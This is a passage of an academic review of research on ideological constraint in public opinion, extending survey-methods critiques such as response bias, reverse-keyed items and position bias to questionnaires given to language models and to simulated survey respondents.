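Smith finds it unbelievable that opinion had moved this far to the right by 1964, when Lyndon Johnson beat the conservative Barry Goldwater in a landslide. Other polls that kept their wording constant showed little change. At least three of the items therefore no longer measured quite the same thing, so it was risky to compare their correlations with those from earlier surveys.

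In 1978 Sullivan, Piereson and Marcus, and separately Bishop and colleagues, argued that the new question format had caused the rise in consistency. The cleanest test is to split one sample at random and give the old questions to one half and the new ones to the other. Both halves answer in the same political climate, so any difference beyond chance must come from the questions. In experiments of this kind, the new questions drew more consistent answers, which supported the critics.

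A habit of agreeing can't by itself explain the low correlations of the 1950s. Agreement was the liberal answer to four of the five old questions in the table, so people who agreed with everything would have raised the correlations among those four. Smith's account suggests that each old question presented a praiseworthy goal, and that many people agreed without noticing that it was controversial. Such agreement would vary from question to question, and this noise would lower the correlations. The number of answer options also fell from five to three, which may have raised the later correlations. Gamma ignores pairs of respondents who tie on either item, and it is usually higher when coarse answers create more ties.

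Another question, about whether the federal government was getting too powerful, raises a separate problem. It stopped correlating with the others between 1968 and 1972. Liberals had become more suspicious of the government, so Nie and Andersen argued that the question no longer separated liberals from conservatives and left it out. That is reasonable on its own, but Smith objects that they applied this rule to only one item. If researchers may drop items whenever the correlations disappear, they will never observe a fall in constraint.

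Smith concludes that the surveys can't show how constraint changed between 1960 and 1964. The change in format could be hiding a real rise, but the other evidence gives little reason to expect one. Rapoport notes that the percentage of people who described parties and candidates in non-ideological terms was almost the same in 1968 as in 1956, and Smith found no growth in political information between 1956 and 1976.

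### Averaging within an issue area

In 2008, Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder returned to measurement error, using scores averaged over many questions. They correlated people's scores in one interview with their scores in a later one, and repeated this with scores based on fewer questions.

Freeder and colleagues reran this analysis with the same 25 economic questions from 1992 and 1996 and divided people into fifths by general political knowledge. The table gives the correlation between the two years for three of the fifths.

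| Items in the score | Least knowledgeable | Middle | Most knowledgeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 25 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

For comparison, party identification usually correlates at 0.75 to 0.85 between interviews. People with a middling level of knowledge look erratic when measured with one question but fairly steady when measured with 25. This is strong evidence that single questions understate how stable people's general outlook is.

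In a panel surveyed in 1972 and 1976, Freeder and colleagues found that average stability rose from 0.43 when they used one economic question to 0.61 when they used four. Using more questions should also reduce how much measurement error weakens the correlations between issue areas. Converse compared single questions, so his method was bound to understate the links between people's underlying positions.

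However, a stable average doesn't imply that someone has an opinion on each question in it. A voter may have a firm general view of how much the government should do but no idea what to think about Medicare or unions. If she guesses on those questions, averaging removes the guesses along with any errors caused by bad wording. Converse was interested in those guesses. Whether voters have a view on Medicare also matters to a government that has to decide about it, and a score built from 25 economic questions can't show this.

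### Knowing what goes with what

Freeder and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had compared the wrong groups. General knowledge, such as knowing who holds a particular office, is only loosely related to knowing which positions belong together, which is what Converse thought people lacked. Freeder and colleagues measured this second kind of knowledge more directly, using surveys that ask people to place the candidates or parties on the same scales as themselves. They counted a respondent as having this knowledge on an issue if the respondent placed the more liberal side to the left of the more conservative one in both interviews.

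The 1972–76 panel included questions about taxes on the rich, guaranteed jobs, health insurance and aid to minorities. The correlation between people's four-item scores in the two years was 0.88 for those who placed the candidates correctly on all four issues and 0.36 for those who placed them correctly on none. The correlation varied much less with general knowledge, from 0.57 in the lowest fifth to 0.67 in the highest. Across six American and British comparisons with four-item economic scores, the average correlation was 0.34 for people with no correct placements and 0.82 for people with four.

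Single questions showed the same pattern. On every issue examined, people who placed the parties or candidates correctly gave steadier answers than people who didn't. Individual respondents were also about 12 percentage points more likely to stay on the same side of an issue when they knew where the parties stood on it than when they didn't, so the pattern isn't just due to some people taking more care with surveys. This is a serious problem for the claim that vague questions explain most of the instability, because everyone in a panel gets the same wording.

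The paper estimates that only about 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on a given policy issue. The estimate starts with the roughly 25% to 50% of people whose placement knowledge puts them in a group with a correlation of at least 0.70. It then excludes people who disagreed with their own party, because their answers often changed even when they knew the party's position. Abortion, marijuana and a few other issues were exceptions. A different threshold for "stable" would give a different share.

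One objection to the second step is that choosing dissenters by their first answer makes dissent look unstable even if everyone's opinion is fixed. Suppose that 90 of 100 informed voters agree with their party on an issue, 10 disagree, and each answer has a 10% chance of landing on the wrong side by mistake. In the first interview, 9 of the 90 will seem to disagree, along with 9 of the 10 who really do. Half of the apparent dissenters therefore answered by mistake, and most of those people will seem to change their minds next time. Some of the difference that Freeder and colleagues found could come from this, though I expect the share depends on how often people make such mistakes.

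### Ideology, idiosyncrasy and instability

Converse's critics and defenders were often measuring different parts of the same answers. Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan separated those parts in *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability* (2018). They used a survey in which 1,137 Americans answered questions on 13 policy issues in January 2014, and 513 of them answered again in late February. Each question offered seven specific policies, with the status quo in the middle.

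Their model splits the variation in answers into three parts. Ideology is the part that a single dimension across all the issues can predict. Idiosyncrasy is the part due to a person's stable views on individual issues that the dimension doesn't predict, such as a conservative's lasting support for legal marijuana. Instability is the part due to answers that change between the two interviews, whether from carelessness or a real change of mind. On average, ideology accounted for 14% of the variation, idiosyncrasy for 42% and instability for 45%.

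People's views on immigration and marijuana were among the most stable in the survey, yet their other opinions barely predicted them. Someone who looked only at correlations between issues would wrongly conclude that people had no real opinions on immigration. Views on unions were both unstable and weakly connected to the rest, which fits Converse's description much better.

These shares also make it possible to work out what each side's preferred method would find in the same people. If every item had the average shares, two items on different issues would correlate at about 0.14. Correcting for instability would raise that to 0.14/(0.14 + 0.42), or 0.25. For a score that averages k items, the correlation between the two interviews would be

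stability = (14k + 42) / (14k + 42 + 45)

This gives 0.55 for one item, 0.69 for four and 0.90 for 25. The average of 25 answers is very stable because they all reflect the shared dimension, while what is specific to each issue mostly cancels out. High stability in a long scale is therefore weak evidence of high constraint. Ansolabehere and colleagues could find highly stable scores in a population where a left-right dimension explains only a seventh of the variation in answers to individual questions.

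The same formula complicates one of Freeder and colleagues' arguments. They found that adding items did little to stabilise the scores of people who couldn't place the parties, and concluded that the opinions themselves were unstable. But if a group's answers share no common dimension, the 14 in the formula becomes zero, and adding items doesn't improve stability, whether the noise comes from empty opinions or bad questions. The result therefore shows that these people's opinions don't form a common scale, but the evidence from single questions is a better guide to where the noise comes from.

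Lauderdale and colleagues also found differences between people. Ideology explained 23% of the variation among the more knowledgeable half of respondents and 12% among the rest, while instability was 38% in the more knowledgeable half and 51% in the other. More knowledgeable people therefore had steadier and more organised opinions. When the model used only one interview, so that politicians could be included, ideology explained 55% of the variation among state legislators and 15% among citizens on the same issues. Converse's contrast between politicians and the public therefore still holds when measured with a much better method than his.

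The shares depend on the researchers' choices. Adding a second dimension raised the share due to ideology from 14% to 24%. Merging the seven answers into three instead raised it to 20%, because people were more consistent about the direction in which they wanted policy to move than about how far. The survey covered prominent issues, and the researchers expect obscure ones to produce more instability and less ideology.

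### Constraint outside the United States

Almost all of this evidence comes from the United States and Britain. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (2026) covers much more of the world, combining 1,299 items from nine international survey programmes and 23 national election studies. The questions differ between surveys, so its statistical model uses the shared ones to place 1.14 million people on common scales, including social liberalism and economic left-right position.

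The correlation between social and economic liberalism could be estimated within 83 countries, and the median was −0.015. In a typical country, then, knowing whether someone is socially liberal doesn't help predict their economic views. The correlation exceeded 0.1 in only 19 countries. It was highest in the United States (0.70), which supplied most of the evidence on constraint, and was 0.46 in Canada and 0.44 in Germany.

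If constraint means that one view predicts another, a negative correlation shows constraint too. In Austria the correlation was −0.47, meaning that socially conservative people tended to be on the economic left. By this definition Austrians are highly constrained, but they combine views differently from Americans. Fourteen countries had correlations below −0.10, so social and economic views were at least modestly linked in 33 of the 83 countries. A test that counts only the American combination of views as coherent would miss 14 of those 33.

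Poor measurement probably doesn't explain the low median correlation. Correcting for the reliability of the scales moves it only from −0.015 to −0.021. The correction multiplies the existing correlation, so it can't turn a value near zero into a strong one. However, the economic scale is weaker, and in many countries it is based on a single question about redistribution, which may capture only part of what people there disagree about in economic policy.

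The study also tested Converse's claim that constraint is concentrated among people who follow politics. In the 11 countries that had both a clear link between social and economic views and a measure of political interest, the correlation was much higher among the most interested third of people than among the least interested third. In the United States, it was 0.15 in the least interested third, 0.30 in the middle third and 0.54 in the most interested third. In countries without a clear link, the correlation stayed near zero at every level of interest, so interest in politics alone doesn't produce the link.

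More interested people answered about the same number of questions as less interested people, so better measurement is unlikely to explain the gradient. The median number of social items was 17 in the least interested third and 18 in the other two, and the median number of economic items was five in all three. The average standard error, the model's estimate of the uncertainty in a person's position, was also almost identical, at 0.308, 0.303 and 0.304.

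This check rules out differences in questionnaire length, but it can't fully rule out differences in the quality of the answers. The model's standard errors would barely reflect uninterested people's more careless answers, because they are calculated as if an item works equally well for everyone. The American decomposition gives a rough idea of the possible effect. If instability makes up 51% of the variation among less knowledgeable people and 38% among more knowledgeable ones, a single answer has a reliability of about 0.49 in the first group and 0.62 in the second. Equal true correlations would then look about 1.3 times as strong in the second group. In the countries with a clear social-economic link, the observed correlation was nearly three times as strong among the most interested people as among the least interested, so noisier answers could account for some of the difference, but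 probably not most of it.

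## Questionnaires given to many models

Researchers who treat each language model as one respondent can use the methods of survey research almost unchanged, but they also face its problems. One is a tendency to answer in the same direction regardless of an item's content, which is fairly small in people but very large in models.

### Trait, bias and noise

Meyer and colleagues measured this tendency with 29 instruments, meaning scales or tasks that each measure one trait. Five came from a 300-item personality inventory, and 24 came from a set of risk-taking tests that includes both questionnaires and choices between gambles. They tested 56 models, 46 with open weights and 10 proprietary, and compared them with 20,993 people who had answered the inventory and 1,507 who had taken the risk tests. They gave each model each item in a fresh conversation and always used its most probable answer.

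Their analysis assumes that respondent i answers item j as follows:

xᵢⱼ = m + kⱼ(θᵢ − m) + bᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θᵢ is the respondent's level of the trait, and kⱼ is +1 for an ordinary item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The respondent's bias, bᵢ, shifts every answer up or down by the same amount, and eᵢⱼ is random noise. In a gambling task, k depends on whether the risky choice is labelled A or B, so a model that always chooses B has a bias even though the task has no statements to agree or disagree with.

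Suppose a model averages 4.2 on the ordinary items of a five-point neuroticism scale and 3.4 on the reverse-keyed ones. Half the difference between the two averages is 0.4, so the model's trait level is 0.4 above the midpoint of 3. The mean of the two averages is 3.8, which is 0.8 above the midpoint, so the model's bias toward agreeing is 0.8. This model is slightly neurotic and strongly inclined to agree. A model that answers 5 to everything has a bias of 2 and a trait level at the midpoint.

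The same reasoning works for a whole group of respondents. Differences in bias move a respondent's two averages in the same direction, while differences in the trait move them in opposite directions. The covariance between the two averages is therefore the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. With enough items to make noise negligible, the correlation ρ between the averages gives the share of the systematic differences that comes from bias:

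bias share = (1 + ρ) / 2

For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 in people and +0.68 in models, so bias accounted for 9% of the differences between people and 84% of those between models. Across all five personality traits, the bias share was 9–16% in people and 81–90% in models. Without the five models that gave the same number for every item, the correlations for models were still between +0.55 and +0.74, or bias shares of about 78–87%.

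Among the open models, which had between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, bias was only weakly related to size, and the relation wasn't statistically significant for any trait. The proprietary models were less biased. Their typical bias matched that of the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice as large on openness and extraversion.

Some models were also biased towards high answers and others towards low ones. Meyer and colleagues therefore doubt that the bias comes from training models to please users, which should mostly make the models agree.

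### How reverse-keyed items change the average correlation

After researchers flip the answers to reverse-keyed items, the trait raises every answer, while the bias raises the answers to ordinary items and lowers the flipped ones. The covariance between two items is the trait variance plus the bias variance if they have the same keying, and the trait variance minus the bias variance if they have opposite keying.

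The average over all pairs depends on how many pairs are of each kind. If a share p of n items is reverse-keyed, the average covariance is

trait variance + bias variance × (n(1 − 2p)² − 1) / (n − 1)

The last factor is 1 when all the items have the same keying. When half are reverse-keyed, it is −1/(n − 1), because slightly more than half of all pairs then have opposite keying. With ten items, 25 pairs have opposite keying and 20 have the same.

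The next table applies the formula to ten items and two invented groups. In both groups, each item has a total variance of 1, so the average covariance equals the mean inter-item correlation. The first group resembles the models, with a trait variance of 0.1, a bias variance of 0.5 and a noise variance of 0.4. The second resembles people, with variances of 0.35, 0.05 and 0.6.

| Reverse-keyed items out of 10 | Mean correlation, mostly bias | Mean correlation, mostly trait |
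|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.34 |

A researcher would conclude that the first group has the better organised trait if they used only ordinary items, but would conclude the opposite if they used balanced items.

The real data follow this pattern closely. Across the 29 instruments, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with the mean inter-item correlation in models and at −0.41 in people. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' mean correlation averaged 0.61, and Cronbach's alpha ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. These figures would normally count as excellent. On balanced instruments, the models' mean correlation fell to about zero, while people's stayed well above zero.

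Meyer and colleagues repeated the analysis under ten conditions, varying whether models could see earlier items, whether the score came from the written answer or the probabilities behind it, and whether the answer scale ran forwards or backwards. The correlation with reverse-keying stayed between −0.83 and −0.95. Reversing the scale for every item couldn't have removed the problem, because all the items would still share any remaining bias.

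Overlooked negation seems to explain little of the models' apparent agreement with opposite statements. Many reverse-keyed items contain a "not", and language models sometimes handle negation badly. But when Meyer and colleagues used only the reverse-keyed personality items without negation, the correlations between the two sets of items barely changed.

A researcher can also change a model's apparent personality by using only ordinary items or only reverse-keyed ones. Meyer and colleagues scored each model separately on the two kinds of item. The gap between the two scores was larger for every model than for the average person, and even Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 showed substantial gaps. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because averaging thousands of people cancels out opposite individual biases. Comparing the models with the median person is fairer, and on two of the five traits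 the proprietary models had gaps no larger than that person's.

### What a near-zero correlation leaves open

According to the equation, models could have traits even though their answers to balanced instruments barely correlate. When half of the items are reverse-keyed, the bias cancels out of the total score, but it still adds variance to each answer and so lowers the correlations between answers.

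In the invented group with mostly bias, the trait accounts for 10 of the 14 units of variance in the total of ten balanced items, or about 71%, even though the mean correlation is only 0.04 and alpha is only 0.32. Alpha is misleadingly low because its formula counts the bias as item-specific noise, although the bias cancels in the total. If the trait variance is less than a ninth of the bias variance, alpha for ten balanced items is negative. Meyer and colleagues found an alpha of −0.52 on one task.

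So a long balanced questionnaire might still detect small but real differences between models. The evidence that these differences are small comes from the trait and bias estimates, which don't have this problem. The models' trait levels clustered near the middle of the scale, while their biases varied widely.

The bias share of 81–90% could also be high because developers trained the same traits into every model, so the models differed mostly in bias. Trait levels clustered near the midpoint, which suggests that this isn't the main explanation, since a strong shared trait should have moved the whole cluster towards one end.

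Some of the risk results may reflect how a model treats gains and losses rather than a preference for one position. In a task that asks for choices between gambles with stated odds, the position of the risky option depends on whether the gambles involve gains or losses. People often avoid risks when they stand to gain and accept them when they stand to lose. A model that had learned this pattern would often choose the option in the same position.

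The study has other limits. Ten proprietary models are too few for most statistical tests, and always taking the most probable answer doesn't show how answers vary in ordinary use. Many items, such as "I like to go to parties", assume a human life, so a better test might find more stable traits. Most importantly for research on values, none of the 29 instruments measures political attitudes or values. A statement about taxes might get a more considered answer than one about going to parties, but the result is still a good reason to check for bias before interpreting any one-sided political questionnaire.

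### Policy surveys, bills and court cases

Political questions can also differ in how clearly they indicate which answer is left-wing and which is right-wing. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, compared the same models on three kinds of item: 46 policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of American voters; 1,221 votes in Congress; and 1,749 Supreme Court cases. They told the models to answer as a voter, a member of the House of Representatives or a judge.

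They coded each conservative answer on the survey as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, then calculated the variance of each respondent's answers. The variance ranges from 0, when all the answers fall on one side, to 1, when they divide evenly. The 41 models that answered the survey averaged 0.60, which made them about as consistent by this measure as people who identified as strong Democrats or strong Republicans, who averaged 0.61. The median voter scored about 0.79.

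For bills and court cases, Aldahoul and colleagues coded a model's vote by whether it matched most Republicans or most Democrats, and a politician's or justice's vote by whether it matched most of that person's own side. The median variance for models was 0.66 on bills and 0.99 on cases. The researchers describe the models as essentially split 50/50 on most items, and suggest that the text of a bill or case rarely makes its political direction obvious.

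That description fits the court cases but not the bills. When every answer is +1 or −1, the variance equals 1 minus the square of the average answer, so it can be converted into the share of answers on the more common side:

| Respondents and items | Variance | Share of answers on the more common side |
|---|---|---|
| Median voter, survey | 0.79 | 73% |
| Strong partisans, survey | 0.61 | 81% |
| Models, survey | 0.60 | 82% |
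| Models, bills | 0.66 | 79% |
| Models, court cases | 0.99 | 55% |
| Members of Congress, bills | 0.19 | 95% |
| Justices, court cases | 0.30 | 92% |

A typical model's answers were nearly as one-sided on bills as on the survey, and were almost evenly split only on the court cases. The comparison with politicians is also weaker than it looks, because a member of Congress who joins a large bipartisan majority counts as loyal to their party, but the same vote by a model doesn't show which party the model favours.

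The conversion also shows that the variance gives no information beyond a model's average answer. Consistency on this measure means only that most of a model's answers fall on one side. The researchers' other measure has a similar weakness. They fitted a statistical model that places each respondent on a left-right scale and used the precision of that placement as a sign of inconsistency. But in this kind of statistical model, two people who answer every question and get the same position also get the same precision, even if their answers follow very different patterns. The measure was higher for moderates mainly because the survey's questions distinguish best between people near the middle.

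The nearly even split on court cases may mean that models lack a general political outlook that extends to legal disputes, or that they have one that the cases measure poorly.

The variance alone can't show whether a model has a political outlook. A model might take the liberal side 82% of the time when it can tell which side is liberal, and otherwise divide its answers evenly. If it could recognise the liberal side in only about one case in six, it would take that side in 55% of all cases. The variance would then be 0.99, about the same as for a model with no outlook.

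The order of the models provides better evidence. If bills were just weak measures of the outlook that the survey measures, averaging over so many of them should still put the models in roughly the right order. Even if each vote had a reliability of 0.01, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.92 for the average of 1,221 votes. Yet GLM 5 Turbo was among the most liberal models on the survey and among the most conservative on bills, while Phi 3.5 MoE showed the reverse pattern.

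Two models are not enough to establish a pattern, and a correlation across the whole panel would be more convincing. Still, such large reversals suggest that votes on bills reflect something other than the outlook behind the survey answers, not just the same outlook with more noise. Answering habits may be part of the reason. Llama 3.2 1B, the only model whose answers depended heavily on the order of the options, was at or near the liberal end on both bills and cases. Some other models answered "Neither" in more than half of the cases, and the researchers left them out of their chart of judicial positions, which includes only 32 of the 40 models.

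The instructions also make the results harder to interpret, because the models answered survey questions as voters and bills as members of the House. A change in their answers could therefore come from either the items or the role. Having models answer the survey questions as legislators would separate the two effects. It would also help to ask models which side of each case is liberal, much as Freeder and colleagues asked voters to place the parties. If models voted consistently on cases where they could identify the liberal side and inconsistently on the rest, the even split would mostly reflect how much information they have about the cases.

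The survey results may also include some response bias. Aldahoul and colleagues shuffled the answer options and most models kept their answers, which rules out a strong preference in those models for whichever option comes first. But a model that prefers the word "Support" wherever it appears would also keep its answers. If "Support" is the liberal answer to most of the questions, such a model would look both liberal and consistent.

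Changing the instructions had a moderate effect. When the researchers reworded the instruction to answer as a voter, or removed the role, agreement with the original answers averaged about 0.7 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. For a model that supports half of the proposals, this means about 15% of its answers changed. The models' general lean would remain, but conclusions about single issues are less secure.

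### Strong positions that average to moderation

Aldahoul and colleagues also divided the survey into eight issue areas and scored each model on a scale where 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 is the average strong Republican. A model that scored 0 in four areas and 1 in the other four would average 0.5, as would a model that scored 0.5 in all eight. The average would describe the second model well but be wrong about the first in every area.

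Mistral Large comes fairly close to the first type, with liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative ones on policing. GPT-4o was much more uniform, and nearly all its positions were close to those of strong Democrats.

The researchers argue that the models' apparent moderation generally comes from strong positions that offset each other. Their survey results only partly support this. Across all combinations of model and issue, the model was more liberal than the average strong Democrat about half the time, but more conservative than the average strong Republican only about 3% of the time. These conservative positions are too few to offset the liberal ones, so most models had a real liberal lean that was stronger on some issues than on others.

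A score beyond the average strong Democrat's is also less extreme than it sounds. Many strong Democrats gave some conservative answers, so anyone who gives the liberal answer to every question in an area will score beyond their average. The 46 questions cover eight areas, with an average of about six per area, so changing one answer can greatly change a model's score in that area.

Real conversations provide a clearer example of the same problem. Aldahoul and colleagues took 1,019 political conversations from a collection of ChatGPT logs and gave the users' questions to five newer models. Three other models judged whether each answer was liberal, conservative or neutral. The original answers, from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, were 12.8% liberal and 6.5% conservative. Those from Grok 4.1 Fast were 20.4% liberal and 13.4% conservative. The liberal lead was 6 to 7 percentage points in both cases, although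 Grok took sides in a third of its answers and the original models in only a fifth. The judges agreed only modestly, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Grok leaned liberal on criminal justice and economic systems, and conservative on war and surveillance. Its average therefore depends on what users asked about, and more questions about the military would make it look more conservative.

The variance measure has a related problem when researchers use it to study the effects of training. Aldahoul and colleagues compared three base models, trained only to predict text, with versions also trained to follow instructions. The base models were near the political centre and had variances at least as high as the median voter's. The instruction-trained versions moved close to strong Democrats, and their variance fell to the level of strong partisans. The researchers suggest that instruction training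 made the models' expressed ideology more coherent.

Lower variance isn't separate evidence of this, because any move from an even split towards one side lowers the variance. A model that switched to the liberal answer on randomly chosen questions would show the same drop. To tell whether training had organised the answers, researchers would have to examine which answers changed together.

### One dimension across 45 questionnaires

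Some differences between models extend across many subject areas, not only politics. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on personality, emotions, mental health and social attitudes. These included scales of moral values, right-wing authoritarianism and support for social hierarchy. The first principal component explained 47.1% of the variance in the 45 scores. With this many models and questionnaires, it would explain only about 8% if the scores were unrelated.

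Plisiecki and colleagues think this result mostly reflects two ways of answering. Models differ in how readily they claim inner experiences, such as bodily sensations and emotions, and in how far they avoid answers that would make them look bad. In people, the same result might suggest one very broad trait.

The researchers gathered several kinds of evidence for this. In one test, they told the models to answer as a typical human. This instruction should reduce disagreement that arises because some models won't claim feelings of their own, and it had some of its largest effects on items about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy. The researchers then scored each model on its original answers, giving more weight to items where the instruction had reduced disagreement the most. This score correlated at 0.86 with the shared dimension. The correlation is high partly because the score and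 the dimension both come from the same answers.

Three psychology students who didn't know the hypothesis rated items on six properties. Items about inner life tended to be associated with one end of the dimension, and socially desirable items with the other. The association was stronger for social desirability. Together, the six properties explained only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items were related to the dimension.

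The 47.1% figure also depends on how Plisiecki and colleagues scored the questionnaires. They gave more weight to items that reflected the main difference between models within each questionnaire, rather than using the standard scores. If one way of answering causes the main difference in many questionnaires, this method makes it stand out in all of them. The 47.1% is therefore a measure of how much those main differences have in common, and it would probably be lower for the individual answers.

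One questionnaire in the set, the Gavagai scale, uses an invented word, and its creators presented it as a reliable measure of nothing. The first factor, a summary dimension much like the first component, accounted for 27.9% of the variance in the models' answers to it, compared with 23.5% for moral foundations, 20.2% for a widely used scale of human values and 19.7% for right-wing authoritarianism. The invented scale has only eight items, and short scales tend to produce higher figures, so its answers aren't necessarily better organised than the others. But the result shows that items can produce a first factor of this size without measuring a real attitude.

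Reverse-keyed items can correct for only one of the two tendencies that Plisiecki and colleagues describe. When half of the items are reverse-keyed, a habit of agreeing cancels out, but a preference for desirable answers doesn't. Someone who wants to look good disagrees with "I worry about things" and agrees with "I keep my cool", as a calm person would. In the equation that Meyer and colleagues use, this preference counts as part of the trait.

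Reluctance to claim experiences can have the opposite effect. A model that avoids claiming to have feelings may reject both "I often feel sad" and "I often feel happy", and this would count as a bias towards low answers in the equation. Some of the bias that Meyer and colleagues found may therefore be a response to the content of the items. This reluctance can't explain all of the bias, because they also found strong bias in choices between gambles, where a model doesn't have to claim any feelings.

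The shared dimension can't be just a habit of agreeing either, because such a habit would push the answers to all the items in the same direction. Models at one end of the dimension agreed more than others that their emotions are overwhelming when they are upset, but agreed less with items about loneliness and impulsivity.

### Narrow disputes and reversed options

Many political questions have answers commonly associated with a particular political camp, so a model can answer them consistently if it has learned which positions go together. Nikolaev (2026), in *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?*, wrote questions on which people in the same camp often disagree, such as whether to use nuclear power or legalise sex work. Countries with broadly similar politics have also settled these issues differently. For example, Germany has closed its nuclear power stations, while France still relies on them.

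Each question puts two opposing positions at the ends of a five-point scale, so a respondent can't support both. Because the positions have no natural order, the models answered each question in both orders. A model that answers 2 in one order should answer 4 in the other. If it answers 2 both times, it has switched sides. The swapped version acts as a reverse-keyed question, which distinguishes an opinion from a preference for one end of the scale.

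Nikolaev found that both large and small models rarely declared themselves neutral and were often incoherent. When the models took a position, they agreed closely with each other. Correlations between models would not show this agreement, because correlations depend on differences.

The incoherent answers fit the idea that models are consistent on partisan questions because they have learned which opinions usually go together. But they could also come from a weak preference combined with a small position bias. Suppose a model favours nuclear power with strength d, and whichever side is listed first gains b. Its support for nuclear power is then d + b when that side is listed first and d − b when it is listed second. The model switches sides whenever b is larger than d, so a switch shows only that the position bias was stronger than the preference.

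Nikolaev chose issues with reasonable arguments on both sides, where preferences are likely to be weak. The same position bias would cause more switches on these issues than on a question about banning abortion, where a model may have a much stronger lean. A high rate of switching is therefore good evidence that a model lacks firm opinions on these disputes, but weaker evidence about its values in general.

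Researchers interpret switches differently for people and models. In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026), people and models choose between values in scenarios that appear twice, with the order of the options reversed. The paper takes a person's switch as a sign of near-indifference and a model's switch as a sign of position bias. By the reasoning above, both factors must be present whenever a person or model switches consistently with the order, since a respondent without position bias wouldn't follow the order consistently and one with a strong preference wouldn't switch at all. People and models therefore differ in the degree of each factor, which the rate of switching alone can't show.

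Training can make a model less sensitive to the order of options without improving its moral judgement in other ways. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to argue about moral questions. Reversing the options changed its answer to 14.3% of ambiguous moral dilemmas before training and 6.6% afterwards. But when the model was given each side's account of a conflict in turn, it agreed with whoever was telling the story almost as often after training (44.0%) as before (45.3%). Its accuracy on a test of identifying the moral of a fable, which has correct answers, fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

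## Simulated survey respondents compared with people

When one model simulates a sample of people from descriptions, a fixed tendency to agree matters less than in comparisons between models. It shifts every simulated person's answers by about the same amount, and a constant shift doesn't affect correlations. Researchers can also describe real survey respondents to the model and check whether the simulated answers correlate with each other as strongly as the real ones do.

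Simulated respondents' answers to different questions usually correlate more strongly than people's answers do. This doesn't necessarily reflect the model's own values, since a model with no preference on taxes or abortion could still answer for Democrats and Republicans as if they all followed the party line.

### Attitudes in the 2024 General Social Survey

Barrie and Cerina compared 28 models with real Americans on 52 attitude items, using polychoric correlations. These extend the tetrachoric method from yes/no questions to questions with several ordered options. Each step up the scale, such as from "disagree" to "neutral", has its own threshold on the hidden attitude.

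The thresholds can differ between groups, so simulated people don't look less constrained just because they avoid the ends of the scale. But the estimates become unstable when some combinations of answers never occur, which is more likely when respondents use only a few of the options.

Barrie and Cerina measured constraint by the first-component share and by effective dependence, which summarises how well the items predict one another. The standard formula for k items is

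effective dependence = 1 − |R|^(1/k)

where |R| is the determinant of the table of correlations. The determinant is 1 if no items correlate and 0 if at least one item can be predicted perfectly from the others. For two items it is 1 − r², so a correlation of 0.5 gives an effective dependence of 0.13.

Sets of items with the same mean correlation can differ in effective dependence. With a mean of 0.24, it is 0.11 for eight items that all correlate equally, 0.23 for the earlier set of four strong and four weak items, and 0.30 for the set with two unrelated topics. The two-topic set scores highest because correlations within a topic count as much as correlations between topics. High effective dependence is therefore not enough to show that opinions on different issues are correlated. The measure also reaches its maximum of 1 if each simulated person's answers to two items match, even if the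 other 50 items are unrelated.

Across the models, simulated people were substantially more constrained than real ones. Barrie and Cerina also calculated the main dimensions of disagreement among real respondents. Simulated people differed from one another more than real people did along the first dimension, and they lacked some of the smaller dimensions. For example, a simulated public might reproduce the divide between liberals and conservatives but miss a smaller divide that cuts across it.

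Bang and colleagues measured the excess correlation on three American surveys. On 12 items from the same General Social Survey, the open models Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B gave answers that were 2.4 and 3.2 times as correlated across issue areas as people's answers. On a survey covering topics such as climate and veterans' care, the ratios were 1.7 and 2.8, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol reached about 4.6. GPT-6.1-Sol's higher figure may partly reflect the format, because it answered all the questions for each simulated person in one call, while the researchers read the open models' answers item by item. Still, nothing in the results suggests that the problem disappears in more capable models.

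### Correlations that come from the description

Barrie and Cerina found that controlling for the described traits removed far more constraint from the simulated answers than from the real ones. Suppose that two opinions correlate at 0.30 in real people, and that each correlates at 0.40 with party. Party then accounts for 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16 of the 0.30, leaving a correlation of (0.30 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.16), or 0.17, among people of the same party. If the opinions correlated at 0.60 with each other and at 0.75 with party in a simulated public, controlling for party would reduce their correlation to 0.09. The simulated people would look more constrained than real people before the adjustment and less constrained after it.

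Some of this difference is built into the method. If researchers send each question in a separate request, the description is the only thing that two answers by the same simulated person have in common. The covariance between the answers to items 1 and 2 is then

cov(x₁, x₂) = cov(m₁(d), m₂(d))

where m₁(d) and m₂(d) are the model's average answers to the two items for description d. Among simulated people with identical descriptions, the covariance is zero. Two real people with the same age, education and party still differ in upbringing, friends and experience, and these can link one opinion to another. If the whole questionnaire goes into one request, the model's earlier answers can also link the later ones.

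A real person's description may also predict very little about their answers. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) studied Lithuanian employees who had completed questionnaires about their work. A regression on profile fields such as age, position and sector predicted individuals' answers only 1.0% better than using how often other people had chosen each option. The profiles lacked nearly all the information that distinguished one employee's answers from another's, yet simulated employees differed only in their profiles, apart from chance. Profiles can be more informative in political surveys, because party and ideology predict many opinions. But Bang and colleagues found that party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in simulated answers as in real ones.

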